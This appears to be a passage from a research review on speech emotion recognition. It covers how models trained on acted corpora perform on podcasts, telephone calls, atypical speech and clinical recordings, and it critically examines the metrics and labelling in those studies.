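In *Performance Gaps in Acted and Naturalistic Speech*, Kawaoto, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained wav2vec 2.0 on four emotions from IEMOCAP. The model's average recall was 74.5% on IEMOCAP but 40.9% on MSP-Podcast, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained on the same number of podcast clips did no better on podcasts, at 38.7%, so IEMOCAP's use of actors may not explain the low score.

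The podcast clips were 55% neutral and included little anger or sadness, so the researchers also selected podcast clips with roughly the same mix of emotions as IEMOCAP. On these, the model trained on podcasts scored 47.4% and the one trained on IEMOCAP scored 38.1%. Training on IEMOCAP instead of podcasts lowered the score by about 9 points. The other 27 points of the gap between 74.5% and 38.1% remained even with podcast training, so most of the gap seems to come from the podcasts themselves or their labels.

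Kawaoto and colleagues then tested the models on six real calls to an IT service desk. The calls contained 298 utterances, of which 283 were neutral, eight happy and seven angry. The model trained on IEMOCAP labelled 222 of the neutral utterances and all seven angry ones "happy".

The model trained on podcasts in their natural proportions recognised 277 of the 283 neutral utterances but labelled all the angry ones "neutral". Its overall accuracy was at least 93%, but it would have been useless for detecting angry customers, the researchers' main purpose.

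These calls also show the effect of emotion rates outside a worked example. The podcast model trained on the IEMOCAP-like mix labelled 112 neutral utterances "happy", compared with six for the one trained on the natural mix. Both training sets had the same number of clips from the same corpus, so the proportions of emotions probably explain most of the difference.

The IEMOCAP model made twice as many of these errors as the podcast model, which had a similar mix, so proportions cannot explain the difference. Telephone sound may have contributed, and so may the polite cheerfulness of service staff, which a listener might reasonably call neutral. These explanations are guesses, because there were only six calls.

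Adding a transcript improved results on the service calls regardless of which corpora the researchers used for training. The researchers suggest that the words people use to express emotion carry over from acted to ordinary speech better than an exaggerated tone does.

### Ordinary telephone conversations

Podcast speakers talk for an audience. For *Switchboard-Affect*, Romana, Narain and colleagues (2025) wanted speech with no audience, so they labelled 10,000 segments of Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between Americans. The segments last 5 to 15 seconds each and total about 25 hours. A computer had connected the callers and given them a topic, such as public education or care of the elderly.

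The researchers trained their raters more thoroughly than the makers of most emotion corpora do. Raters studied definitions and example recordings, then took a test on 20 clear segments, which 29 of 35 passed. For each segment, six raters chose a main emotion from a list that included contempt, tenderness and calmness, and rated valence, activation and dominance.

Training raters evidently does not remove the ambiguity of mild emotion. Agreement on the main emotion was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, and only 67% of segments got a consensus label. Raters most often disagreed about whether a segment was emotional, or confused related emotions such as anger and contempt. Agreement was higher on the scales for valence (0.40), activation (0.53) and dominance (0.48).

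Neutral was the most common label and happiness the most common emotion, while fear was rare. Most of the emotion was mild. The labels do not show how often emotions occur in telephone calls, because the researchers used a model to select varied segments and reduce the share of neutral ones.

They then tested four existing models on the segments with a consensus label. The table shows F1 scores.

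| Model | Emotion labels used in training | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Happiness | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion2Vec | IEMOCAP | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Odyssey | MSP-Podcast | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Whisper-GRU | MSP-Podcast | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o with audio | None | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Emotion2Vec found none of the angry segments, although IEMOCAP contains about 1,100 angry turns. Its training examples included people shouting at airline staff, and annoyance in a polite conversation with a stranger sounds quite different. GPT-4o, which had no specific training in speech emotion, found a third of the angry segments and had the best average score. It may have relied partly on the words. When given only the transcripts, it identified fear more often than any other emotion.

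All the models recognised sadness and happiness better in ordinary conversation than on podcasts, and anger was the only emotion they recognised worse. Romana and colleagues suspect that people show sadness and happiness more openly to one listener, but anger more openly to an audience. How common each emotion was in the two kinds of speech may also contribute, because a model's F1 score for an emotion tends to rise when that emotion is more common.

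Concordance for valence was also about the same as on podcasts, at 0.65 to 0.69. Activation was harder to predict than on podcasts, with a concordance of 0.21 to 0.46.

Odyssey found 94% of the sad segments, but its F1 score implies that only about a quarter of its "sad" labels were correct.

### Atypical speech

Illness can change how a person sounds, whatever their mood. *Affect Models Have Weak Generalizability to Atypical Speech* (Narain, Romana and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion models on 11,184 recordings of 434 people. Most of the speakers had Parkinson's disease, and others had cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease of the nerves that control movement) or Down syndrome. Speech-language pathologists had rated how hard each recording was to understand, how harsh the voice was and how little its pitch varied.

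In some recordings, people read out commands for a digital assistant. The researchers judged these to be overwhelmingly neutral, so a good model should rarely label them sad. The table shows the share of commands that each model labelled sad, both in these recordings and in a separate dataset of typical speakers.

| Model | Typical speakers | Atypical speech, less monotonous | Atypical speech, more monotonous |
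|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey | 4% | 48% | 76% |
| Emotion2Vec | 21% | 31% | 51% |
| GPT-4o with audio | 1% | 5% | 21% |

Harsh voices and unclear pronunciation had similar effects. Odyssey labeled 70% of the harsher commands sad, compared with 50% of the less harsh ones. It labeled 69% of the harder-to-understand commands sad, compared with 49% of the clearer ones.

Differences between the two datasets, such as their microphones, might explain some of the gap between typical and atypical speakers, but they cannot as easily explain the gap between the two groups of atypical recordings, because both groups come from the same dataset.

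SpeechBrain, whose emotion labels came only from IEMOCAP, did not err towards sadness as other models did. It classified 53% of the more monotonous spontaneous recordings as happy, compared with 33% of the less monotonous ones. Nobody had labelled the emotions in these recordings, but there is no obvious reason for the more monotonous speakers to be happier. Narain and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training on acted speech. That is possible, but SpeechBrain differs from the other models in other ways too.

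This looks like a change in P(y given x), the probability of an emotion label given the speech, so adjusting for how often each emotion occurs would not correct the error. The study did not include people with schizophrenia, whose flat speech could mislead these models in the same way.

### When transfer works

Training a model on one kind of speech can still help it recognise emotion in another. For *Classifying the emotional speech content of participants in group meetings* (2021), Morgan, Bhattacharya and colleagues recorded 14 meetings in which groups of three or four people discussed which supplies they would need to survive on the moon. The speech was spontaneous, and 78% of it was neutral. The researchers trained four neural networks on labelled utterances from the meetings, with and without prior training on IEMOCAP.

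Pretraining on IEMOCAP raised average recall from 23.8% to 32.2% in one network and from 30.0% to 32.6% in another, but lowered it by 1 to 1.5 points in the other two. Guessing among the five emotions would give 20%, so even the best result was poor. When the networks predicted ratings instead, pretraining slightly improved three of the four, but the best average score came from a network that had not been trained on IEMOCAP. This is modest evidence that acted speech can help, and the method still needed about 4,500 labelled utterances from the meetings.

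In *Analysis of Emotion Annotation Strength Improves Generalization in Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Palotti, Narula and colleagues found that acted speech was as useful for training as speech from online videos. They trained one model on RAVDESS and CREMA-D and another on two video corpora, then tested both on held-out videos. Each model had a weighted F1 of about 90% but a Matthews correlation of only 0.11. On the latter measure, guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, so the two kinds of training were equal mainly because neither worked well.

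Stricter labels improved transfer in that study. In CMU-MOSEI, one of the video corpora, raters scored the strength of each emotion, and researchers usually count any trace of an emotion as a positive label. When Palotti and colleagues ignored the faintest traces, the score of a model trained on CMU-MOSEI rose from 0.13 to 0.20 on CREMA-D, but only from 0.18 to 0.19 on RAVDESS. Raising the threshold further reduced both scores almost to zero.

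The largest gains come from an audio language model. *HyPASE* (2026) describes a way to tune such models on MELD and tests the result on three other corpora without further training. Compared with untuned Qwen2-Audio, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 66.7% on SAVEE (a small British acted corpus), from 51.5% to about 76% on IEMOCAP and from 50.4% to about 56% on RAVDESS.

A model can evidently learn something from sitcom dialogue that applies to other speech, but some of the gain may come from learning how to answer this type of question. Zhang and colleagues got 72% on RAVDESS from Qwen2-Audio without any tuning, just by wording the instruction differently. All three test corpora are also acted, so the result doesn't show that the tuned model would do better on ordinary conversation.

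More varied training data may help as well. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), a model trained on the Thai corpus, which has 200 speakers, recognised emotion in German and Italian acted speech better than one trained on IEMOCAP, which has ten. Models trained on IEMOCAP's improvised scenes did better on most other corpora than those trained on its plays.

### What adaptation requires

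The easiest approach is to adjust a model with unlabelled clips from the new setting. Dong and colleagues tried eleven such methods. Some push the model towards more confident predictions, and others train it on its own predictions. These methods rely on the assumption that each clip has one clear answer, which the researchers think is wrong for emotion.

The most successful method in the cross-corpus tests, T3A, leaves most of the model unchanged. For each emotion, it averages the features of the new clips that the model labels with the highest confidence, then classifies the rest by comparing them with those averages. This raised accuracy on RAVDESS from 37.8% to 43.8%, but on IEMOCAP only from 50.0% to 50.2%. No method gained more than 0.2 points in the move from IEMOCAP's plays to its improvised scenes.

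Another method, LAME, reduced accuracy on RAVDESS to 28.7%. A clinic would need some labelled recordings to tell whether a method raised or lowered accuracy, so these methods save less labelling than they appear to.

Machine-made labels are another option. Narain and colleagues had GPT-4o rate valence from transcripts of the atypical speech and trained Odyssey to predict those ratings from sound. For the less intelligible recordings, the correlation between Odyssey's predictions and GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.31, with no loss on Switchboard. But GPT-4o also supplied the test ratings, so the improvement shows closer agreement with GPT-4o, not with the speakers. Telling GPT-4o's audio version that a speaker's voice was harsh or monotonous raised the share of neutral answers by only two to three points.

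Human labels from the target corpus help much more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training on part of each corpus raised Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 by an average of 23.7 points over its best result without training. The trained model outperformed earlier models trained on the same corpora in seven of the eleven corpora with at least 5,000 clips, but in none of the nine with fewer than 1,000. A clinic that labelled a few hundred utterances might therefore gain little from this method.

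Even a corpus as large as MSP-Podcast is no guarantee, since Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 on it stayed below 40 after training.

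## Tests on clinical recordings

Tests on recordings of consultations or therapy sessions are rare and mostly small, and the two most direct ones date from 2026. The cross-corpus tests described above used no such recordings.

### A spine clinic in Shenzhen

Between January and April 2026, Yeung and colleagues collected audio from consultations at the spine clinic of the University of Hong Kong–Shenzhen Hospital. The clinic was filming the consultations, with patients' consent, to make educational videos for social media. The researchers took one stretch of Mandarin speech from each of 31 patients and 34 relatives. The clips average 18 seconds and total about 19 minutes.

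People who agree to appear in such a video may be calmer or more guarded than other patients. The researchers also excluded anyone with a psychological illness, which leaves out the people mental health software is meant for.

Up to six raters, all of whom had first passed a test based on acted Mandarin speech, labelled each clip as happy, sad, fearful, angry, surprised or neutral. Each clip was given its most common label, except that a clinician decided the clips with the worst agreement. Median kappa was 0.23. The published values fit a calculation in which 0.23 means that four of six raters chose one emotion and the other two both chose another. Kappa was below zero for 14 of the 65 clips, which by the same calculation means that at most three raters agreed.

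The researchers ran three open models, SenseVoice, FunASR and emotion2vec+, without further training. SenseVoice and FunASR produced matching labels for every clip. FunASR is a toolkit that passes speech to other models, so it may have been running SenseVoice. The table therefore shows two models and a program that labels every clip "neutral".

| | Clips | SenseVoice, correct | emotion2vec+, correct | Always "neutral", correct |
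|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38 | 37 | 32 | 38 |
| Sad | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Happy | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fearful | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprised | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Angry | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall accuracy** | | 61.5% | 55.4% | 58.5% |
| **Average recall** | | 24.6% | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| **"Per-class accuracy"** | | 87.2% | 85.1% | 86.2% |

SenseVoice recognized 97.4% of the neutral clips and half of the happy ones, but none of the clips for the other four emotions. It got 40 clips right, compared with 38 for the program that labels every clip "neutral" and 36 for emotion2vec+. SenseVoice's average recall is (97.4 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6, or 24.6%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Yeung and colleagues report the 24.6% as "weighted sample accuracy".

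They also report a "per-class accuracy" of 87.2%, which looks excellent but means very little. To calculate it, they treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the six results. For anger, a clip counts as correct if it is not angry and the model calls it something else. A model can therefore miss all three angry clips and still be 95% accurate on anger, because the other 62 clips count in its favour. Each wrong answer lowers the result for only two emotions, the correct one and the one the model chose. With six emotions, the average is

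1 − 2e / 6

where e is the share of clips the model gets wrong. SenseVoice got 25 of 65 wrong, which gives 87.2%. Always answering "neutral" gives 86.2%, and a program that got every clip wrong would still score 66.7%. A version that gives rare emotions more weight has the same problem, with 92.5% for SenseVoice and 91.9% for always answering "neutral". Yeung and colleagues themselves warn that these high figures come largely from true negatives.

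Published benchmark results would not have predicted this failure. SenseVoice's weighted accuracy (presumably overall accuracy) on IEMOCAP was 65.7%, only about four points higher than in the clinic. But its macro-F1 on IEMOCAP was 67.9%, which it could not have reached by recognising little except neutral speech.

The results were worst for the patients. SenseVoice labelled 16 of their 31 clips correctly, the same score as always answering "neutral". It recognized at most one of the patients' 15 emotional clips, which included all three angry clips in the test and seven of the nine sad ones. It did slightly better with relatives, labelling 24 of 34 clips correctly, where always answering "neutral" would have scored 22.

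Bad labels might explain some of the misses. Agreement was lowest for two of the emotions that the models never detected, with an average kappa of 0.08 for fear and 0.01 for surprise, compared with 0.76 for happiness. But SenseVoice also did poorly on the 39 clips with a kappa of at least 0.2. It got 25 of them right, only two more than if it had labelled every clip neutral, and missed all ten that were sad, angry, fearful or surprised.

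The test is too small to give a reliable figure for any single emotion. A model that usually finds 40% of fearful clips would still miss all five in the test about 8% of the time. SenseVoice's misses across the sad, fearful, surprised and angry clips combined are harder to explain by chance. If it usually found one in seven of these clips, it would miss all 21 only about 4% of the time.

Yeung and colleagues call the gap between laboratory and clinic "structural", but their study cannot show what causes it. Training on acted speech is one possible cause. The room was also noisy, the doctor wore the microphone, and the researchers' noise reduction may have removed quiet details of the patients' voices. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, and a model trained mainly on other languages may misclassify those pitch changes as emotion. Worry or pain may not fit any of the six labels. Recording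 Mandarin actors in the same room with the same microphone would show how much of the problem comes from the setting.

### Frustrated patients on the telephone

In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real patients to test models trained on IEMOCAP. The recordings are of follow-up calls that an automated voice agent made to eye patients, so the patients were not talking to a clinician. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company that supplied the calls.

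The researchers asked only whether a patient sounded frustrated. To find likely frustration in more than 2,000 calls, they chose patients who had given low satisfaction ratings or had said they did not want an automated clinician. Three raters labelled turns from six of these calls, and the researchers used 75 frustrated turns and 75 others. Kappa between pairs of raters was 0.67 to 0.78, far higher than in the spine clinic. Agreeing on one yes-or-no question is easier than agreeing on six emotions, and these raters could also listen to the surrounding turns.

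The researchers built the detectors by extracting features from 1,810 IEMOCAP turns with WavLM, a pretrained speech model, and training simple classifiers on those features. They counted anger and frustration as "frustrated" and everything else as "not frustrated". In one version, they first reduced the IEMOCAP audio to telephone quality. The table shows average recall, where guessing would score 50%.

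| Classifier trained on IEMOCAP | Other IEMOCAP turns | Patients' turns |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, original sound | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| Support vector machine, telephone quality | 77.4% | 68.0% |
| Logistic regression, original sound | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| Logistic regression, telephone quality | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Number of words only | 62.3% | 58.0% |

All four voice classifiers scored 6 to 11 points lower on patients but still did better than chance. This is the best direct evidence that a model can learn something from IEMOCAP that applies to patients. However, the emotion tested is common in IEMOCAP, and there is no reason to expect the same result for fear. The weaker classifiers were also barely better than a program that only counted words.

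Telephone sound quality does not seem to explain the drop. Training on telephone-quality speech did not consistently help. The researchers also tested two general-purpose audio models on IEMOCAP clips with and without a simulated telephone line. With the simulation, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.2% for one model and rose from 80.0% to 83.3% for the other.

The detectors did worse on 24 more calls, in which the researchers kept every turn that a rater could label. Of these 564 turns, 65 (11.5%) were frustrated. The best kind of IEMOCAP classifier had an average recall of 62.8%, compared with 74.0% on the first six calls when the researchers averaged five versions of it. If it were equally good at recognising frustrated and other turns, about 18% of the turns it flagged would be frustrated. A single rater labelled all 24 calls, so differences in the labels may account for some of the decline.

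The researchers also trained the same kind of classifier on the 30 clinical calls, always testing it on patients it had not heard. It scored 63.0% on the 24 calls, practically the same as the classifier trained on actors. The clinical training set was much smaller, at 714 turns, so a larger one might do better, but the comparison suggests that a modest collection of real recordings may not solve the problem.

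Much of the difficulty came from how little patients said. About 59% of their turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in IEMOCAP. One patient answered "No." to a question about pain and "No." again eighteen turns later, when the agent began to recite a summary. The raters heard frustration only in the second answer, but the two look identical in a transcript. Given transcripts alone, five audio language models each found only three or four of the 39 frustrated one-word turns.

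When given the audio and told to listen to the delivery, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, but it also flagged 77 of the 278 that were not frustrated. With the audio and a general instruction, it found four. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash found four even when told to listen to the delivery, so a clinic could lose this ability by updating its software.

Very short turns are hard to classify whether the speaker is an actor or a patient. On one-word turns, the best model's results for the two groups were within four points of each other. IEMOCAP contains few such turns, so the problem has little effect on the usual scores. It may be less severe in other clinical conversations, such as psychotherapy, where patients do more than answer routine questions.

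### Couples in therapy

Some earlier research on therapy reported much higher scores. *Machine learning for the recognition of emotion in the speech of couples* (Crangle, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used 18 sessions of about an hour each with three couples, recorded over two years in a quiet room at Stanford University. The microphones were a foot from each person's head, and each partner wore a cap with 128 sensors to record brain activity.

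Coders watched the videos with a transcript and marked where each stretch of anger, sadness, joy, tension or neutral speech began and ended. Each word took the label of its stretch. The researchers added tension, a label absent from IEMOCAP, MELD and RAVDESS, because something close to fear often came up between partners. Tension covers nearly half of the roughly 69,000 labelled words, and less than a third are neutral. In most sessions, the researchers transcribed only the parts with significant emotion, so these proportions exaggerate how emotional the sessions were.

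Crangle and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the six people, using only that person's sessions. From sound alone, the best models labelled between 81% and 95% of words correctly. The 95% score is less impressive because 85% of that man's words were labelled tension, though his model also found 71% to 79% of his joyful, sad and neutral words.

The test method probably inflated all of these scores. The researchers used random forests, which combine many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the words. They tested each word with the trees that had not been trained on it, but those trees had usually been trained on neighbouring words, which were spoken moments earlier or later and mostly had the same label. The researchers also used a fixed 240-millisecond clip from the start of each word. Since 64% of words were no longer than that, many clips overlapped, and the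 same fragment of sound could be in both the training and test data. Training on some sessions and testing on others would be fairer.

Crangle and colleagues did not test any of the models on a new patient, and they argued against doing so because people express emotion too differently. If they are right, a therapist would need hours of labelled recordings of each patient before the software was useful. The researchers also dropped one of the emotions from three people's models because those people had expressed it in fewer than 50 words. A model built this way could not recognise anger the first time a patient expressed it.

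Crangle and colleagues also cite a 2006 study of calls to a medical emergency centre. It reached 59.8% for anger, fear, relief and sadness, using the callers' words as well as their voices. Fear should be more common and easier to hear in such calls than in a spine clinic, so the result suggests that models can recognise real fear when they have enough examples to learn from.

### Interviews about depression

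*Emotional Dynamics in Semi-Clinical Settings* (Hadžić, Ohse and colleagues, 2025) applied emotion2vec+ to 217 German interviews about symptoms of depression. Supervised psychology students interviewed participants from the general population. Each participant completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depression. Sixty scored 10 or more, the usual threshold, and 157 scored less.

The researchers removed the interviewers' speech, cut the rest into 28,486 segments of 2.5 seconds and had the model label each one, without first training it on the interviews. Its developers had trained it partly on about 40,000 hours of speech with machine-made emotion labels, so its poor results in the spine clinic cannot be attributed simply to training on acted speech.

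On average, the model labelled 46% of a participant's segments neutral, 16% sad, 8% happy, 4% fearful and less than 1% angry. It put another 16% in a category for noise and other emotions. Nobody had labelled the emotions in these interviews, so the researchers could not check whether the model's labels were right. They cite its F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.98 on two German corpora, but its performance in Shenzhen shows that such scores don't guarantee accuracy on other recordings.

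The depressed group had more segments labelled sad and fewer labelled happy. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.029 and p = 0.043), and the researchers compared eight categories, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one significant difference by luck. The correlation of 0.31 across all participants is firmer evidence that people with more sad segments tended to have higher depression scores.

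Seven emotions and interview length together explained 23.7% of the variation in depression scores. Most of that may come from length, which was the strongest predictor. Length had a correlation with depression of 0.45 for the whole interview and 0.38 for the participant's own speech, so it might explain 15% to 20% of the variation on its own. People with more symptoms have more to say about them, and measuring how long they talk doesn't require an emotion model.

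The published averages for length of speech must be the wrong way round, which is why they seem to contradict this explanation. They are given as 290 seconds for depressed participants and 422 for the others, but only the reverse order matches the overall average of 327 seconds.

Segments labelled sad became more common in the last quarter of the interview, and neutral ones less common. This could be a real change of mood, but all the interviews followed the same guide, so the later questions might have led people to speak more quietly or slowly. Telling these explanations apart would require emotion labels from the participants or from listeners, which the study didn't have.

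### Separating patients from controls

An emotion model can help detect depression even if its emotion labels are wrong. Suppose the model labels all quiet, monotonous speech "sad". Depression makes many people speak that way, so depressed people will get more "sad" labels, even when they are bored or describing a pleasant weekend. A second program can then learn that people with more "sad" labels are more likely to be depressed. It would work equally well if the same segments were labeled "disgusted", because it uses only the number of labels.

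Errors on single segments also matter less over a whole interview. Suppose the program labels 25% of a depressed person's segments "sad" and 15% of anyone else's. One "sad" label is weak evidence of depression, but over the roughly 131 segments per interview that Hadžić and colleagues had, a depressed person would get about 33 "sad" labels and someone else about 20. If the segments were independent, chance would typically move each total by only four or five. Real groups overlap much more because people have different voices, but a difference too small to follow a patient's feelings can still help a screening program.

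Lombardo and colleagues describe models trained to distinguish happy from sad speech using three outside corpora in German and English. The models separated depressed patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.71. Like Bhalla and colleagues' result with RAVDESS and IEMOCAP, this suggests that emotion corpora can help detect depression, but not that the models recognised when a patient felt sad.

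In their 2025 review of 14 studies, Jordan and colleagues found that many separated patients from healthy people with an accuracy of 70% to 80% or an AUC of about 0.8. They see this as promising for early screening. But they left out studies that analysed emotion without relating it to a diagnosis or an outcome, so their review cannot establish how well software recognises emotion during a consultation.

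In one of the few studies that did name emotions, participants watched videos chosen to evoke particular emotions and then answered questions aloud. Researchers trained a model on the eNTERFACE emotion corpus and used it to give each recording a probability for every emotion. A second model used these probabilities to distinguish bipolar disorder, unipolar depression and good health with 77% accuracy. The second model could have learned from consistent errors in the first model's emotion estimates as well as from correct estimates.

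Another study in the review, closer to what a therapist might want, trained models on participants' own reports of their emotions. The participants included people who had recently left hospital after having suicidal thoughts. The best AUC for predicting the reports was 0.78, which suggests that some felt emotion is audible in patients' speech. The reported emotions of people with suicidal thoughts varied less than those of other participants, and this difference separated the groups with an AUC of 0.79. A program that detects only strong negative emotion could miss this pattern.

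The direction of a vocal cue can differ between groups of patients. In a third study, agitation was associated with a higher risk of suicide in men but a lower risk in women, so a fixed rule that agitated speech means danger would have been wrong for the women. Training separate models for each sex, starting from a speech model already tuned to recognise emotion, gave 81% balanced accuracy.

Some of the reported scores may be inflated. One group reported 98.7% accuracy at detecting depression in the DAIC-WOZ interviews, while another, described by Lombardo and colleagues, reached 76.3% on the same collection. The gap might be due to better methods, or to clips from the same person appearing in both the training and test sets. Jordan and colleagues also judged five of the 14 studies they reviewed to have a high risk of bias in how they chose participants, three because they had no healthy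 comparison group and two because their samples were not representative.

### Why clinical recordings are scarce

Jordan and colleagues found few or no datasets that suit both emotion recognition and mental health research. They propose shared competitions, which helped emotion researchers compare their methods, but say patient confidentiality is an obstacle.

A voice is harder to anonymise than a transcript. Researchers can delete names and places from the text of a therapy session, but friends and colleagues may still recognise the patient's voice in a recording. Software that disguises the voice may also remove the cues in pitch and voice quality that convey emotion. Labelling reduces privacy further, because several strangers have to listen to what the patient told a therapist in private.

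The researchers who obtained recordings relied on unusual arrangements that affected whom they could study. Yeung and colleagues used patients who had agreed to appear on social media. Hadžić and colleagues interviewed members of the public rather than patients in treatment. Crangle and colleagues needed couples willing to wear sensors on their heads and be recorded over two years. Michael and colleagues could include only callers who agreed to research at the start of the call, and callers already annoyed at reaching a machine might well refuse.

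Ufonia's recordings also have to stay within the company, so outside researchers cannot relabel the 24 calls that had only one rater, or test a new model on them. DAIC-WOZ is easier to obtain, which helps explain why so many studies use it, but it has no emotion labels. CBT-Audio avoids the restriction on sharing by using role-plays and demonstrations.

Hospitals could run other people's models on their own recordings and release only the scores. Patients would still have to consent, and hospital staff would have to do the labelling, which is slow. Crangle and colleagues' transcribers marked the start of each word to within 5 to 10 milliseconds, which took so long that the team completed it for only two of the 18 sessions.

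## Labels and datasets made for therapy

Some researchers have looked for labels that suit clinical conversation better than a short list of emotion names. They rate how distressed a patient seems, how a person evaluates a situation, or whether a person's facial expression contradicts their words. None of the projects below uses the voice codes that psychotherapy researchers already have. Most rely on role-plays or volunteers because recordings of patients are hard to obtain.

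### Distress ratings in CBT-Audio

Hu and colleagues built CBT-Audio from 96 educational YouTube videos that demonstrate cognitive behavioural therapy. It contains 1,802 patient turns, totalling about 7.3 hours of speech. Each turn has a distress rating from 1 (calm) through 3 (moderately distressed) to 5 (overwhelmed).

The researchers generated these reference ratings automatically. They gave OpenAI's GPT-audio 1.5 the audio of each turn and the text of the three previous turns, and asked it to describe in a sentence or two how the patient felt. A second model then found which of the five level descriptions was closest in meaning to this answer, and that level became the rating. The researchers ran the procedure three times and took the median rating.

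They then had ten open audio language models rate the same turns from the sound, the transcript or both. The models always received the previous turns as text. The table shows each model's mean error, the average distance in points between its ratings and the reference ratings.

| Model | Sound | Transcript | Both | Did adding sound to the transcript help significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.824 | 0.746 | 0.720 | Yes |
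| Qwen3-Omni | 0.785 | 0.873 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Ultravox-v0.5 | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.895 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.931 | No |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.062 | 1.133 | 0.987 | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.129 | 1.089 | 1.079 | No |
| Voxtral-Mini | 1.106 | 1.115 | 1.104 | No |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.156 | 1.143 | 1.106 | Yes |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 1.114 | 1.156 | 1.137 | No |
| SALMONN | 1.606 | 1.585 | 1.601 | No (significantly worse) |

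Adding sound to the transcript reduced the error for eight of the ten models, four of them significantly. The gains were small, and among those four they ranged from 0.026 points for Gemma-4-E4B to 0.146 for Kimi-Audio. Sound alone was no more reliable than the transcript alone, since it was significantly better for three models and significantly worse for three others.

In one video, a student with symptoms of depression says that she can't be bothered to try any more. She sounds hesitant and close to tears, and the reference rating for her distress is 5. Two of the three best models rated it 3 when given only the transcript, and all three rated it 4 with the sound.

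In another video, a patient finishes a difficult exercise and says "I feel proud". The reference rating is 1. The same three models gave ratings of 1, 1 and 2 from the transcript, but all gave a 3 from the sound. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models mistook the emotion in her voice for distress.

### Testing the CBT-Audio results

CBT-Audio is acted speech, like the older corpora, because actors, trainees or clinicians play all the patients. Judging by their titles, 38 of its 96 videos are parts of four longer role-plays, which reduces its variety. The significance tests treat every turn as independent, but turns by the same performer are likely to be similar, so the small gains from sound are less certain than they look.

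The reference ratings depend heavily on how the researchers obtained them. When they asked GPT-audio for a number instead of a description, its ratings clustered at the lowest level. The researchers preferred descriptions because these spread the ratings across the scale, which makes models easier to compare, but a wider spread is not evidence that the ratings are accurate.

Five experts with backgrounds in clinical work, counselling and mental health research rated 194 turns from eight of the videos. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.439, and any two of them gave the same rating about half the time. Their consensus was within one point of the reference rating on 81.4% of turns, with a mean error of 0.856. Gemma-4-E4B had a lower mean error, 0.720, but on a different set of turns. A model can therefore score well by resembling GPT-audio, even where clinicians would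 disagree with both.

The models ranked similarly on those 194 turns and on the full dataset, with a correlation of 0.88. This supports using CBT-Audio to choose between models, but it doesn't confirm that sound helps. GPT-audio was instructed to judge from the sound, so its ratings may reflect cues missing from the transcript, and that choice itself produces some benefit from adding sound. The experts also heard the sound, but comparing the three conditions against their ratings would at least remove GPT-audio's influence.

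One example raises a further doubt about the labels. A patient who is afraid of driving rates her anxiety as she imagines each step. She laughs as she rates starting the car, saying "That's a nine", and the reference rating is 1, or calm. That may describe how she sounds, but a therapist would also want to know how anxious she says she is.

A mean error is also hard to interpret without knowing what error a constant guess would produce. Hu and colleagues chart the distribution of the reference ratings without giving counts, but SALMONN's results allow a rough estimate of that error. SALMONN agreed with the reference ratings only at chance level, as you would expect if it gave almost every turn the same answer.

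Suppose SALMONN, given only the audio, always answered 1. Its mean error of 1.606 would put the average reference rating at 2.606. It was within one point on 34.2% of turns, so 34.2% of the ratings would be 1 or 2. Its root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 1.929, which limits how far the ratings can spread. Given these figures, 46% to 58% of the ratings would be 3, and always answering 3 would give a mean error of 0.71 to 0.79. The result is the same if SALMONN always answered 5. If it always answered 2 or 4, the best constant guess would have a mean error of 0.79 to 0.97.

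Six of the ten models had errors above 0.97 in every condition, including two of the four that improved significantly with sound. Gemma-4-E4B probably does better than a constant guess, but perhaps not by much on this measure. It was within one point on 90% of turns, but a constant guess might do as well. If SALMONN always answered 1, a program that always answered 2 would be within one point on 80% to 92% of turns. Gemma-4-E4B's rank correlation of 0.587 with the reference ratings is better evidence that it beats a constant guess, because a constant guess cannot rank turns.

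### Appraisals instead of emotion names

In appraisal theories, an emotion arises from how a person evaluates a situation: whether it was expected, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps or hinders what they want, and whether they can cope with it. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can predict these evaluations better than it can predict emotion names.

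THERADIA is a French corpus of people doing computerised memory and attention exercises with help from an on-screen assistant controlled by a hidden experimenter. The original participants were older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment. Researchers added 52 young adults with an average age of 21. To provoke emotion in 32 of these young adults, they made some exercises misleadingly easy or hard and had the assistant criticise or congratulate the participants.

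Six trained students rated 1,496 clips of the young adults, averaging 8.4 seconds each. They rated the intensity of 23 emotions and five dimensions: novelty, pleasantness, whether events suited the person's goals, ability to cope, and arousal. The dimensions can separate states that valence and arousal alone might not. For example, clips with stronger annoyance or despair were rated less pleasant, but only stronger despair was associated with events that worked against the person's goals.

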